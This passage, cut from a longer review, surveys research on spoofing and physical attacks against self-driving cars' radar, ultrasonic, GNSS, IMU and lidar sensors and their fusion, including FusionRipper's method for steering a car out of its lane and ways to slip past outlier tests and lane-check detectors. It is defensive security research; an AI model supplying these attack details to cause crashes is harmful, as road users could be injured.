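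Hunt and colleagues then put the attacker's equipment in one moving car and the victim radar in another. The radar missed the attacker's car, which was pulling away, and instead detected a ghost approaching. The researchers processed the radar data afterwards, so no vehicle braked or steered in response. The experiment shows that a moving attacker can infer a sweep pattern and use it in real time. It does not show that the attack works on a commercial radar or changes how a car drives.

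### False angles

An object's direction is harder to falsify than its distance or speed. A radar calculates direction from small phase differences between the signals at its antennas. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) explains that these differences depend on where a signal comes from, so an attacker cannot set them just by changing the signal's delay or frequency. Hunt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker is already in the direction where the ghost should appear. This assumption fits an attacker in the car ahead, but not one at the roadside who wants a ghost in the middle of the lane.

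Some researchers have nevertheless produced false angles. *Who is in Control?* does this with several attackers beside the road, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* reports ghosts at chosen angles. GHOSTRADAR, which Xiao, Zhou and Yan present in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, also controls distance and angle. Its average errors, measured only in a simulator, were 0.45 metres and 2.67 degrees. At 50 metres, an error of 2.67 degrees moves a ghost about 2.3 metres sideways, which could put it in the wrong lane.

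### Tags and tiles that alter reflections

Passive attacks need no transmitter. The attacker places an object in the scene that absorbs or redirects the radar's signal, and so does not have to copy the radar's sweep or predict its timing.

*MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes tags made from three kinds of material, which absorb the radar signal, reflect it strongly or change its polarisation (the direction in which the wave oscillates). The tags can hide an obstacle or make a false one appear. In tests in 20 environments, they falsified distance in 97% of trials, angle in 96% and speed in 91%. The average error was 1.3 metres in distance and 38 degrees in angle.

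These rates are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a fast-moving vehicle. In the default test setup, the obstacle was only 4 metres from the radar, which ran at 24 GHz instead of the 76–81 GHz of newer car radars. Hunt and colleagues also note that an attacker must design each tag for a particular radar and place, and cannot move the false object during the attack.

TileMask targets radars that use a neural network to recognise objects. The network learns how strongly different parts of a car reflect the signal. Zhu and colleagues covered small 3D-printed bases with metal tiles tilted at different angles, so that some reflected more of the signal back to the radar and others less. They used a computer model to choose tile angles and positions that would make the network miss the car.

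Two such objects, with a total area of 0.06 square metres, were enough to hide a parked sedan. The researchers covered them with a pizza advertisement, which the radar signal passes through. They then drove a car with a radar towards the sedan, from 20 metres away to 2 metres, 40 times with the objects and 40 times without. The network detected the sedan in 95% of radar frames without the objects and 7% with them. With the objects in place, it never detected the sedan beyond 8 metres, and it detected it in 20% of frames at closer range. A similar pair of objects in a backpack cut detection of a pedestrian from 89% to 5%.

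The shape of the objects matters, since two metal-covered boards at random angles hid the car in only 7% of frames. Zhu and colleagues designed the tiles with full knowledge of the network, but the tiles also hid the car from three other networks in 50% to 72% of frames. They hid a different sedan in 88% of frames, but a simulated SUV in only 38%.

Active spoofing was much less effective against the same network. A spoofing signal added digitally to the radar data made the car disappear in only 15% of frames, because a single strong false reflection left most of the car's reflection pattern intact. Learned detectors may therefore resist some transmitters but be vulnerable to objects that cost about $10 each.

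However, all the runs started within 20 metres of the sedan, and a car travelling at 60 km/h has to start braking by that distance. The results therefore show a danger at low speed, but not what happens at the longer distances that matter on faster roads. The researchers also used a development radar and published research networks, not a production car's braking system.

### Randomised sweeps and other defences

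The most direct defence is to make the sweep unpredictable by slightly varying the start time of each frame, the time between sweeps or the sweep rate. Hunt and colleagues tested random start times that typically varied by about a microsecond. A timing error of that size moves a ghost by 150 metres, so an attacker cannot place one accurately. When they published, no commercial millimetre-wave radar offered such randomisation.

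Randomising the radar's timing did not stop the attackers from hiding objects. Their system detected the randomisation and switched to a much broader removal signal, which covered about 1,000 metres of distance and still hid the target. In effect, randomisation forced the attackers to jam the radar. This is an improvement if the car can detect jamming and slow down instead of assuming that the road is clear.

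Random start times should reduce accuracy only slightly, but larger changes to the sweep have greater drawbacks. The highest speed a radar can measure without ambiguity is its wavelength divided by four times the interval between sweeps. At 77 GHz, lengthening that interval from 20 to 30 microseconds lowers this limit from about 49 to 32 metres per second. The combined speed of two cars approaching each other on a country road can easily exceed the lower limit.

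Randomisation should also be less effective against the mmSpoof device, because it reflects each sweep as it arrives and doesn't have to predict when the sweep will start. A 10% change in the sweep rate would move a ghost with a 30-metre offset by only about 3 metres. As with lidar, randomisation doesn't protect against passive objects such as tags and tiles.

Software could look for the unusual clutter that a removal attack leaves on the radar's grid. Hunt and colleagues think a neural network could do this, but they expect it to need a lot of computing power. They knew of no commercial system that did it. A car can also compare its radar with its cameras and lidar, although *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports hiding a car from all three with two small objects.

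### Ultrasonic parking sensors

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an ultrasonic sensor receives the echo from an obstacle 1 metre away after about 6 milliseconds. Because sound is slow, an attacker needs far less precise timing than with lidar or radar. An error of one millisecond moves a false obstacle by only 17 centimetres.

A false echo that arrives before the real one can make a car stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Jamming can drown out the real echo, and the car's response then depends on whether its software treats the lack of a clear echo as a fault or as empty space. Yan, Xu and Liu demonstrated both attacks on production cars in 2016 and also showed that sound-absorbing foam can hide an object.

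Ultrasonic sensors' short range and use in parking limit the danger of these attacks. The attacker has to be close by, and the likely result is an unnecessary stop or a low-speed collision, though such a collision can still badly injure a person behind a reversing car. Randomly varying the sound bursts would make false echoes easier to reject, but it would not stop attackers from jamming the sensors or using foam to absorb the sound.

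## Satellite positioning and motion sensors

An attack on lidar or radar gives a car a false picture of its surroundings, whereas an attack on positioning can leave that picture correct but give the car a false location. If that location is a metre to the right of the car's true position, the car steers a metre to the left to return to the centre of its lane, and so leaves the lane. Even perfect perception may not keep the car on the road because, as *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) points out, perception in such cars only detects obstacles, while localisation alone determines whether the car has left its lane.

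### How a receiver finds its position

Each GNSS satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The receiver's clock is much less accurate than the atomic clocks on the satellites, and an error of one microsecond would add 300 metres to every distance. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position, and needs at least four satellites to solve for all of them. Correcting for the clock error also lets the receiver supply the exact time.

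*Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that a spoofer changes the arrival times of satellite signals. If a signal seems to arrive 10 nanoseconds late, its satellite seems 3 metres further away. If every signal is late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, so it computes the wrong time but the right position. To change the position, an attacker has to delay the signals by different amounts, so that all the distances fit one false location.

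### Jamming, sudden jumps and slow takeovers

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely weak on the ground and a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A car whose GPS is jammed, much like a car in a tunnel, can continue by matching lidar scans to a map, but it cannot rely on its IMU alone for long. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is half a metre out after 10 seconds and 18 metres out after a minute.

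Civilian signals are also easy to imitate. Their format is public so that anyone can build a receiver, and the signals traditionally contain nothing that proves where they came from. The receiver cannot query the satellite to check. Shen and colleagues cite a basic spoofer that cost $223. Spoofing also happens outside the laboratory, most visibly to ships.

The crudest method is to overpower the real signals abruptly, which makes the reported position jump. Software can easily reject a jump of 500 metres in one second, because the car would have had to travel at 1,800 km/h.

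In a carry-off attack, the false signals initially match the real ones, so the receiver's calculated position doesn't change. The attacker gradually strengthens the false signals until the receiver tracks them instead, and only then starts to shift the position. A drift of 20 centimetres per second looks like ordinary driving but crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than 18 seconds. The attack is difficult because the false signals have to match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing. According to Zhang and colleagues, spoofers can often control the position only to within metres, whereas a car can leave its lane after an error of less than one metre.

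The false positions can also misrepresent how the car is moving. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a "stop" attack, in which a stationary car seems to move, and an "overshoot" attack, in which a moving car seems to stand still. In a "turn-by-turn" attack, small changes lead the car along the wrong route.

### How a Kalman filter weighs a satellite fix

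Most self-driving cars combine the satellite position with other evidence instead of following it directly. They usually do this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that gives more weight to sources with less uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found 18 papers on fused localisation at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used a Kalman filter.

Suppose the filter only has to estimate how far a car is from the centre of its lane. It keeps an estimate and a variance, P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Between fixes, it uses the IMU to predict how the car has moved, and P grows because the IMU is imperfect. A new satellite fix comes with its own variance, R. The filter then calculates a gain, K, and updates both the estimate and P:

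K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (fix − old estimate)

new P = (1 − K) × P

Suppose the old estimate is correct, R is 1 and the fix is 2 metres wrong. If P is 0.04, a typical error of 20 centimetres, K is about 0.04 and the estimate moves by about 8 centimetres. If P is 1, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves by 1 metre.

Filters usually also have an outlier test, which compares the size of the disagreement with the uncertainty. A common version, the chi-squared test, treats a fix as an outlier if

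(fix − old estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.841

The largest error that passes is therefore about 1.96 × √(P + R). An uncertain filter both accepts larger errors and gives them more weight:

| | P = 0.04 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain K | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Largest error that passes the test | 2.0 m | 2.8 m |
| Shift in the estimate from that error | 8 cm | 1.4 m |

A single false fix can thus do about 18 times as much damage when the filter is uncertain.

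The error also has to remain after the next lidar fix. In the example with P = 1, the false fix leaves the estimate 1 metre off and reduces P to 0.5. An accurate lidar fix with a variance of 0.01 would then remove 98% of the error, while one with a variance of 1 would remove only a third. An attacker does best to wait until both the filter's estimate and the lidar fix are uncertain. The attacker can't observe either variance from outside the car, so they have to infer when both are high.

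### The first attack on fused localisation

Before 2020, researchers generally expected sensor fusion to defeat GPS spoofing, because the position estimate would not depend on GPS alone. Shen and colleagues were the first to test this for self-driving cars, using the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo. The software combines GPS, lidar and an IMU in a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test, and its reported average error was 5.4 centimetres.

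Using a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, the researchers first searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in each 10-second window. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres takes a car off the road, and one of 2.4 metres takes it into the oncoming lane. In 76% of the windows, no attack could cause even a 0.9-metre error. In artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. Fusion worked well here because five lidar fixes arrived between every two GPS fixes and corrected the estimate.

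In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The false fixes had moved the estimate so far that the filter rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In the example above, with P at 0.5 and a lidar variance of 0.01, it would begin once the estimate was 1.4 metres off. The effect occurred mostly when sensor noise and imprecise map matching made both the filter's estimate and the lidar positions relatively uncertain.

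The researchers then designed FusionRipper, an attack that looks for such moments. The attacker drives behind the victim's vehicle and sends false signals with a small, constant offset. Normally the vehicle hardly reacts. If the vehicle drifts as far as the lane line, the filter is probably giving the false position fixes unusual weight, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset.

The table shows the best results on the Sunnyvale recording for attacks of up to two minutes.

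| Method | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

On this recording and five from a Korean dataset, FusionRipper took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. It usually needed about half a minute.

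These rates are for the best attack settings for each recording, which the researchers found by trying many combinations. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance. When the researchers chose settings using four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the success rates fell to 84% and 81%. These lower rates still assume that the attacker has first practised on cars of the same model.

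The attacker also has to follow the victim for up to two minutes and track its position to within centimetres. When the researchers tripled the expected errors in the false positions, the success rates on the Sunnyvale recording were 84% and 74%. The attack assumes the false signals look about as precise as real ones, because the filter would otherwise give them less weight.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, 2021) tested the FusionRipper attack by inserting false positions into recorded data. In a simulator, the attack made the complete Apollo system drive into a barrier and a stop sign. No one transmitted false signals to a moving car, and only one of the systems tested was production-grade. FusionRipper worked on two other fusion programs, but random false positions usually worked on those too, so the result is weak evidence about a well-tuned car. Companies such as Waymo do not publish their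 software, so whether they are vulnerable is unknown. The paper reports that the team informed 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix.

### Later attacks

Shen and colleagues found no strong link between the IMU's measurements and the take-over effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). They found that K for satellite fixes rises when a car accelerates, so the filter relies more on GPS. False positions also caused larger errors at higher speeds. An attacker can therefore watch for a car that is pulling away from a standstill or cruising fast, instead of testing it with a constant offset. The attacker could also brake in front of the victim to force it to slow down and accelerate again.

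Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared this method with FusionRipper on an Apollo dataset. Their attack took the car off the road in 82% of attempts, against 59.5% for FusionRipper, and into the oncoming lane in 73.5%, against 45.5%. It was also more predictable and never took longer than 32 seconds, whereas FusionRipper sometimes took nearly 80. But FusionRipper's 59.5% is far below its original 98%, and below the 84% that Shen and colleagues measured with large position errors. The rates depend heavily on the test conditions, so neither attack's rate is a good estimate of the danger on the road.

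The same researchers also tested a real vehicle running Apollo, and it hit the kerb after attacks on a straight road and in a turn. This test is stronger evidence than a recording because the vehicle steered itself in response to the false positions. However, it drove at only 1 to 4 metres per second (up to about 14 km/h), and the researchers injected the false positions through software because the law restricts GPS spoofing.

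Other work has sought to evade the outlier test. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) presents an attack that passes the chi-squared test and makes a car drive off the road. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) attach a spoofer with its own IMU to the victim vehicle. Because this IMU moves with the vehicle, the spoofer can estimate the position the vehicle's filter predicts and keep the false fixes close to it. The spoofer also accounts for how its earlier false fixes have changed the filter's estimate. Jung and Yoon report injecting false values without detection, but an attacker would need to reach the vehicle and leave a device on it.

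*Effect of GNSS Spoofing on GNSS-IMU Data Fusion-based Vehicle Pose Estimation* (2025) combined real IMU data from a drone flight with increasingly false satellite data, which corrupted estimates of the drone's speed and especially its orientation, as well as its position. Errors in a car's estimated position and heading can also corrupt its predictions of where other road users will go.

### Attacks on lidar-based localisation

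Lidar can correct a false GPS position through scan matching. The software finds the car's position by shifting and rotating each new point cloud until it fits a map or an earlier scan as closely as possible. False points can make the wrong position fit best, more easily in places with few distinctive shapes, because fewer real points conflict with the false ones.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses a score to find places where scan matching is vulnerable. In real-world experiments, the attack caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane, in three popular algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends such attacks to places with many distinctive shapes, such as cities and indoor spaces, by optimising the shape and timing of the false points. Its proposed defence, which uses a vehicle's standard sensors, detected the position errors with more than 90% accuracy and suppressed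 sudden drift.

These attacks also matter for GPS spoofing because they weaken the source that usually corrects a false position. GPS spoofing can also distort the lidar point cloud, because a car moves during each lidar scan and some systems use GNSS data to correct for that movement. One such attack that Zhang and colleagues review requires the victim's lidar data, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

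### Sound and electromagnetic interference

An IMU needs no outside signal, but its parts can still respond to one. Most vehicles use tiny chip-based accelerometers and gyroscopes. An accelerometer of this kind contains a small mass on springs and measures how far the mass moves. Sound at the structure's resonant frequency, at which it vibrates most strongly, can shake the mass and produce a false reading. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of attacks on virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, describes the measurement as

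measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × cos(2πFt + φ)

where A is the strength of the vibration that reaches the sensor, F its frequency, t the time and φ its starting phase. This vibration should average out to zero, but two design flaws can turn it into a constant false acceleration. If it is too strong for the amplifier, the amplifier can cut off its peaks unevenly and so shift the average.

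The other flaw is that the sensor's electronics sample the acceleration only at regular intervals. If the vibration completes a whole number of cycles between samples, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle and the readings look like steady acceleration. If the frequency is off by 1 hertz, the false acceleration swings back and forth once a second, and its effect on speed mostly cancels out. *TPatch* (2024) notes that an attacker needs the victim's live sensor readings to keep the sound synchronised, which is difficult in real driving.

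Electromagnetic interference can enter through a sensor's circuits, power supply or signal wires. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a remote attack that corrupted communication between a drone's IMU and flight controller, causing the system to fail.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice because the source must be close to the sensor and precisely aimed. In open air, sound pressure 10 metres from a small speaker is a tenth of that at 1 metre. The vehicle's body blocks some of the remaining sound, and soft mountings can absorb vibration before it reaches the chip. Metal shielding and proper grounding reduce electromagnetic interference.

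Fusion also limits the damage. A false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared would produce a position error of 5 metres in 10 seconds if nothing corrected it. But Apollo's lidar provides a position fix every 0.2 seconds, and in that time the error grows by only about 2 millimetres if the filter keeps correcting the speed as well. Large false readings could be more dangerous. The outlier test compares each fix with a prediction from the IMU, so it doesn't check the IMU itself, and a sufficiently wrong prediction could make the filter discard correct positions.

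Drones are more exposed than cars because they cannot stay stable without their IMUs. Some flight controllers contain several IMUs with different resonant frequencies, so that one sound is unlikely to disturb them all. *Banshee* (2026), which studies attacks on drones' camera mounts, suggests comparing the gyroscope's readings with the motion visible in the camera images. It also considers soundproofing, which adds weight and cost and may still let very loud sound through.

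### Checks on the satellite signal

A receiver can check whether the distances to its satellites are consistent with one another. This catches a single faulty satellite, but not a spoofer who falsifies all the distances consistently. The receiver can also look for a sudden rise in signal strength. But in cities this causes many false alarms because reflections from buildings make the strength vary so much, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

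A receiver with several antennas can test for spoofing better, because real signals come from all over the sky while those from a single spoofer come from one direction. The receiver works out each signal's direction by comparing when its waves reach the different antennas. This requires special, precisely synchronised hardware that many vehicles lack. A spoofer with transmitters in several places would also be harder to recognise.

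Authentication adds cryptographic proof that a signal came from a satellite. Europe's Galileo system already offers this through its OSNMA service, and a scheme called Chimera would do the same for GPS. But Aldeen and colleagues say that the vast majority of autonomous vehicles on the road have older receivers that cannot use either. Authentication also does not stop jamming, and an attacker may be able to record authentic signals and replay them with a delay.

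### Comparison with motion and maps

A car can also compare its satellite position with the movement measured by its IMU and wheel sensors. This works well against sudden jumps. To catch a slow drift, the software has to add up many small discrepancies, because each one looks like normal noise. Aldeen and colleagues cite a monitor that took less than a minute to detect drifts of only centimetres, but the FusionRipper attack can succeed in about half that time.

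Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train a neural network to track the discrepancy over time. On one dataset, the network detected the start of both attacks within four measurements, but two attacks are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. A spoofer that copies the vehicle's motion, like the one Jung and Yoon describe, would leave a much smaller discrepancy to detect.

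Map data can expose a false position in a river or a building, but not one in the next lane or on a parallel street, and attackers can choose routes that fit the road network. Matching camera images to a detailed map is more precise, but the map needs frequent updates, and changes in light, weather or season can make the images hard to match.

Aldeen and colleagues built a detector that compares manoeuvres instead of exact positions. A vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text together, identifies the car's manoeuvre from camera images, speed, acceleration and turning rate. If the car is turning right while the satellite data indicates a left turn, the system raises an alarm. The researchers tested it on drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, to which they added simulated attacks. It caught every wrong-turn and stop attack and classified 88% to 93% of overshoot cases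 correctly. It does little against FusionRipper because it is not designed to detect slow sideways drift, during which the car seems to be driving straight ahead in both sets of data.

### Lane checks

The most direct defence against sideways drift is to check the car's position against the lane markings. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents LD3, which uses a camera to measure the car's position in its lane. If the fused position drifts to the right, the car steers left, so the fused and camera positions move apart. LD3 adds up the differences over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

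In four recorded drives, LD3 detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. An existing method that predicts a vehicle's motion from a physical model did little better than guessing. That method works for drones when the attacker wants to move them by tens of metres, but a car can leave a narrow lane after drifting less than half a metre.

Detecting the attack is not enough, because the car still has to steer while it brakes. In a test where the car braked but kept steering by the fused position, more than 75% of attacks on one motorway recording still succeeded. LD3 therefore gives less weight to whichever source is pushing the car further from the lane centre.

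The researchers also tested LD3 on a full-size vehicle platform in a car park. With the defence, the vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than 2 metres, and they had to stop it by remote control. The test was easier than real driving because the vehicle moved at no more than 4 metres per second and got the lane positions from a map instead of a camera.

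LD3 cannot work without lane markings, which many junctions lack. This may matter less than it seems, because the attacker cannot choose exactly when the filter becomes vulnerable. Of 1,813 simulated attacks, only 15 reached their goal on an unmarked stretch. But the researchers did not consider simultaneous attacks on localisation and lane detection.

An attacker who knows the system could also try to stay below its threshold. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculate that such an attacker could normally move the car by 0.7 metres, and by up to 1.29 metres when lane detection is unusually inaccurate. They consider this safe because they count an attack on a local road as successful only at 1.3 metres, but by the 2020 study's 0.9-metre standard, the larger shift would take the car off the road. That shift is an upper limit rather than a likely result, because it would require very precise control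 and inside knowledge.

Even when LD3 works as intended, it stops the car in its lane, so an attacker could still cause a stop in moving traffic on a motorway.

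## Sensor fusion as a protection and as a target

Combining GPS with lidar and an IMU did not reliably protect a car's position estimate. Cars also combine sensors to detect the objects around them, and researchers who attack a single sensor often recommend this kind of fusion as a defence. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of perception attacks, of which 16 propose fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they describe.

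### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' data before it looks for objects. It may combine raw measurements, for example by matching each lidar point to a pixel in the camera image. It may also combine features, the numbers that a neural network calculates from raw data to describe edges, shapes and surfaces. Some researchers call this second variant mid-level fusion. Many recent designs place camera and lidar features on a shared map of the road seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and a single network then detects objects on this map.

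In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished detections. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule for a camera and a lidar. The software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and compares it with the camera's box:

overlap = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one box

The two boxes count as the same object if the overlap exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Suppose both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 0.67 and they match. If the offset grows to 40 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.43 and they no longer match.

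Both kinds of fusion depend on calibration, which means knowing exactly how the lidar is positioned and angled relative to the camera. In late fusion, the designer must also decide what the car does with a box from one sensor that has no match from the other. This decision largely determines which attacks the car resists.

### Why fusion should help

The argument for fusion as a protection is that sensors fail in different ways. Darkness weakens a camera but not a lidar, and a laser pulse that fools a lidar does not change a radar echo. An attacker would therefore have to fool several sensors about the same object at once, which should be much harder than fooling one.

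Suppose an attack fools the camera in 30% of frames and the lidar in 30% of frames. If the failures are independent, both sensors are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of frames. If the failures have a shared cause, they can coincide every time, and both sensors are then wrong in 30% of frames. Between these extremes,

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the failure rate of each sensor and ρ is the correlation between the failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, more than twice the figure for independent failures.

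Whether the car makes a mistake depends on how it handles disagreement between its sensors. One rule is to accept an object if either sensor reports it. The car then misses a real object only if both sensors miss it, but it accepts any ghost that either one reports. If the car instead requires both sensors to agree, it rejects a ghost that only one reports, but it misses a real object whenever either sensor does. With three sensors, the car can also accept an object that at least two of them report.

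| Rule | Real object missed, independent failures | Ghost accepted, independent failures | Either error, fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a detection from either of two sensors | 9% | 51% | 30% |
| Require both sensors to agree | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| Require two of three sensors to agree | 22% | 22% | 30% |

The table assumes that the attack fools each sensor 30% of the time. Even if the attacker can reach only the lidar and the camera is always right, neither two-sensor rule can protect against both ghosts and hidden objects. The either-sensor rule never misses a real object but accepts every ghost that fools the lidar, while the agreement rule accepts no ghosts but misses every object that the attacker hides from the lidar.

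A designer might prefer the either-sensor rule because hitting a pedestrian is worse than braking for nothing, but a car that brakes for every false detection is also dangerous in traffic. Most fused detectors use a neural network that has learned how much weight to give each sensor, rather than a fixed rule. The trade-off remains but is harder to see, and the network may have learned to rely almost entirely on one sensor.

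### Failures with a shared cause

The premise that sensors fail differently is plausible for signal attacks, because cameras, lidars and radars respond to different signals. It is much weaker for physical objects, because an object's shape determines both where lidar points land and how its outline and shading look in a camera image. An attacker who changes the shape therefore changes both measurements.

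Cao, Wang and colleagues exploited this in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) by designing a 3D-printed object that the driving software would not detect from either sensor's data. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) reuses the method and explains it. The attacker starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, its surface a mesh of small polygons. The attacker then calculates how moving each corner of the mesh would affect the detector's confidence, moves the corners slightly to lower it, and repeats. Two further terms in the calculation keep the surface smooth enough to print and the shape close enough to the original that it doesn't look suspicious.

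This is a white-box attack, but the attacker doesn't have to synchronise anything once the object exists. Every passing sensor measures the same altered shape, which the attacker has chosen to make the sensors fail together. The 9% figure is for independent failures, so it is of little use to a designer assessing such an object.

Adding more sensors does not necessarily protect a vehicle. The 2024 study *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* hid a car from camera, lidar and radar with two small objects. The attack combined reflective objects with adversarial patches, which are patterns calculated to mislead a neural network, to affect different sensors instead of relying on shape alone.

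Bad weather or poor light can also weaken one sensor while another is under attack. Suppose a laser attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar in 96% of frames, and the camera detects the pedestrian in 90% of frames by day but only 50% at night. Under the either-sensor rule, the car would miss the pedestrian in about 10% of frames by day and 48% at night. The lidar attack is the same in both cases, so average failure rates understate the danger from an attacker who can choose a time and place where the camera works poorly.

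### False points that match the camera image

Some attacks defeat sensor fusion by fooling only one sensor. The clearest example for lidar is the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which puts false points on the line of sight to a real object. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region behind one box in a camera image. Everything in that region appears in the same part of the image, whatever its distance, so the camera's correct detection of the real object seems to confirm the false points.

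This can work because of the overlap rule. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the false points form a car of the same size at 30 metres on the same line of sight. The false car's box, when projected onto the image, is a third wider and taller than the real one. If the boxes have the same centre, their overlap is (30/40)² = 0.56, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At 20 metres the overlap would be 0.25, and the match would fail. With this threshold, the attacker could place the false car anywhere from about 28 to 57 metres away.

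The rule checks direction closely but distance only loosely, because a flat image contains little direct information about distance. If the lidar still detects the real car, that car's lidar box matches the camera box better than the ghost's does, and a rule that allows only one match per camera box would leave the ghost unconfirmed. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the real echoes with false ones.

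Zhang and colleagues describe the frustum attack as a way to make lidar dominate the fused result. According to their survey, many other lidar attacks can also reach the car's planning software only if the fusion stage gives the lidar more weight than the sensors that contradict it. The frustum attack meets this condition more easily because its false points are consistent with the camera image. However, it needs a real object in a suitable place, so the attacker cannot use it to create a ghost object on an empty road.

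An attacker can also attack a fusion system through its camera alone. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) did this to camera-lidar detectors, using patterns that affect only the camera images. The lidar still measured the scene correctly, but its data cannot prevent an error if the network gives it too little weight.

### Camera-radar fusion under attack

The most detailed recent measurements of this imbalance come from *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five fusion models, two of which detect objects, on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Each test altered only the camera images or only the radar points.

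The eight camera attacks blurred the images or distorted them as an extra lens in front of the camera would. Some of the blurring imitated the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser. The three radar attacks changed the measured distances, added ghost points or deleted real ones. None required knowledge of the models' internal design.

The table shows the mean average precision (mAP) of the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

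| Attack | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur, weakest setting | 0.363 → 0.290 (−20%) | 0.473 → 0.407 (−14%) |
| Camera: Gaussian blur, strongest setting | 0.363 → 0.272 (−25%) | 0.473 → 0.353 (−25%) |
| Camera: extra lens, strongest setting | 0.363 → 0.270 (−26%) | 0.473 → 0.366 (−23%) |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 0.380 → 0.365 (−4%) | 0.575 → 0.530 (−8%) |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 0.380 → 0.372 (−2%) | 0.575 → 0.537 (−7%) |
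| Radar: 70% of points deleted | 0.380 → 0.370 (−3%) | 0.575 → 0.559 (−3%) |

The camera largely made up for bad radar data, but radar did not make up for blurred camera images. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the models use radar. Radar produces far fewer points than a camera has pixels, so the models typically look for possible objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that fit one of them. A false radar point in an empty part of the road matches no object in the image, so the software discards it. The models also give less weight to radar points that look unreliable.

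The detectors resist many radar ghosts because radar contributes so little that deleting 70% of its points hardly matters. Radar therefore cannot replace the camera in an attack or in thick fog, and on these results a car with such a detector behaves much like one with only a camera.

The loss of a quarter under camera attack may also understate the damage. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, but the cars in nuScenes have six cameras facing different directions. If the score counts objects on all sides, as it normally does for this dataset, the five untouched cameras would keep it high even if the detectors missed almost everything in front. This would also explain why RADIANT's score stayed near 0.27 under almost every strong attack, no matter how much more the researchers blurred the images.

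The radar results need more caution. The camera and radar tests have different starting scores, and there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blur with that of a share of missing points. With 10% ghost points, both detectors scored slightly better than with clean data, so small differences probably mean nothing. The radar attacks were also untargeted. An attacker who removed the echo of one car, as in the MadRadar experiments, or placed ghosts where the camera already detects an object, could do more harm than the average score suggests.

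### A lidar that runs one second late

Fusion also requires the sensors' data to come from the same moment, which gives attackers a target that a single-sensor detector does not have. Zhang and colleagues used nuScenes data to test BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar detector that works on a bird's-eye view. They ran it once with the two sensors synchronised and once with the lidar data delayed by one second. With the delay, the detector put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

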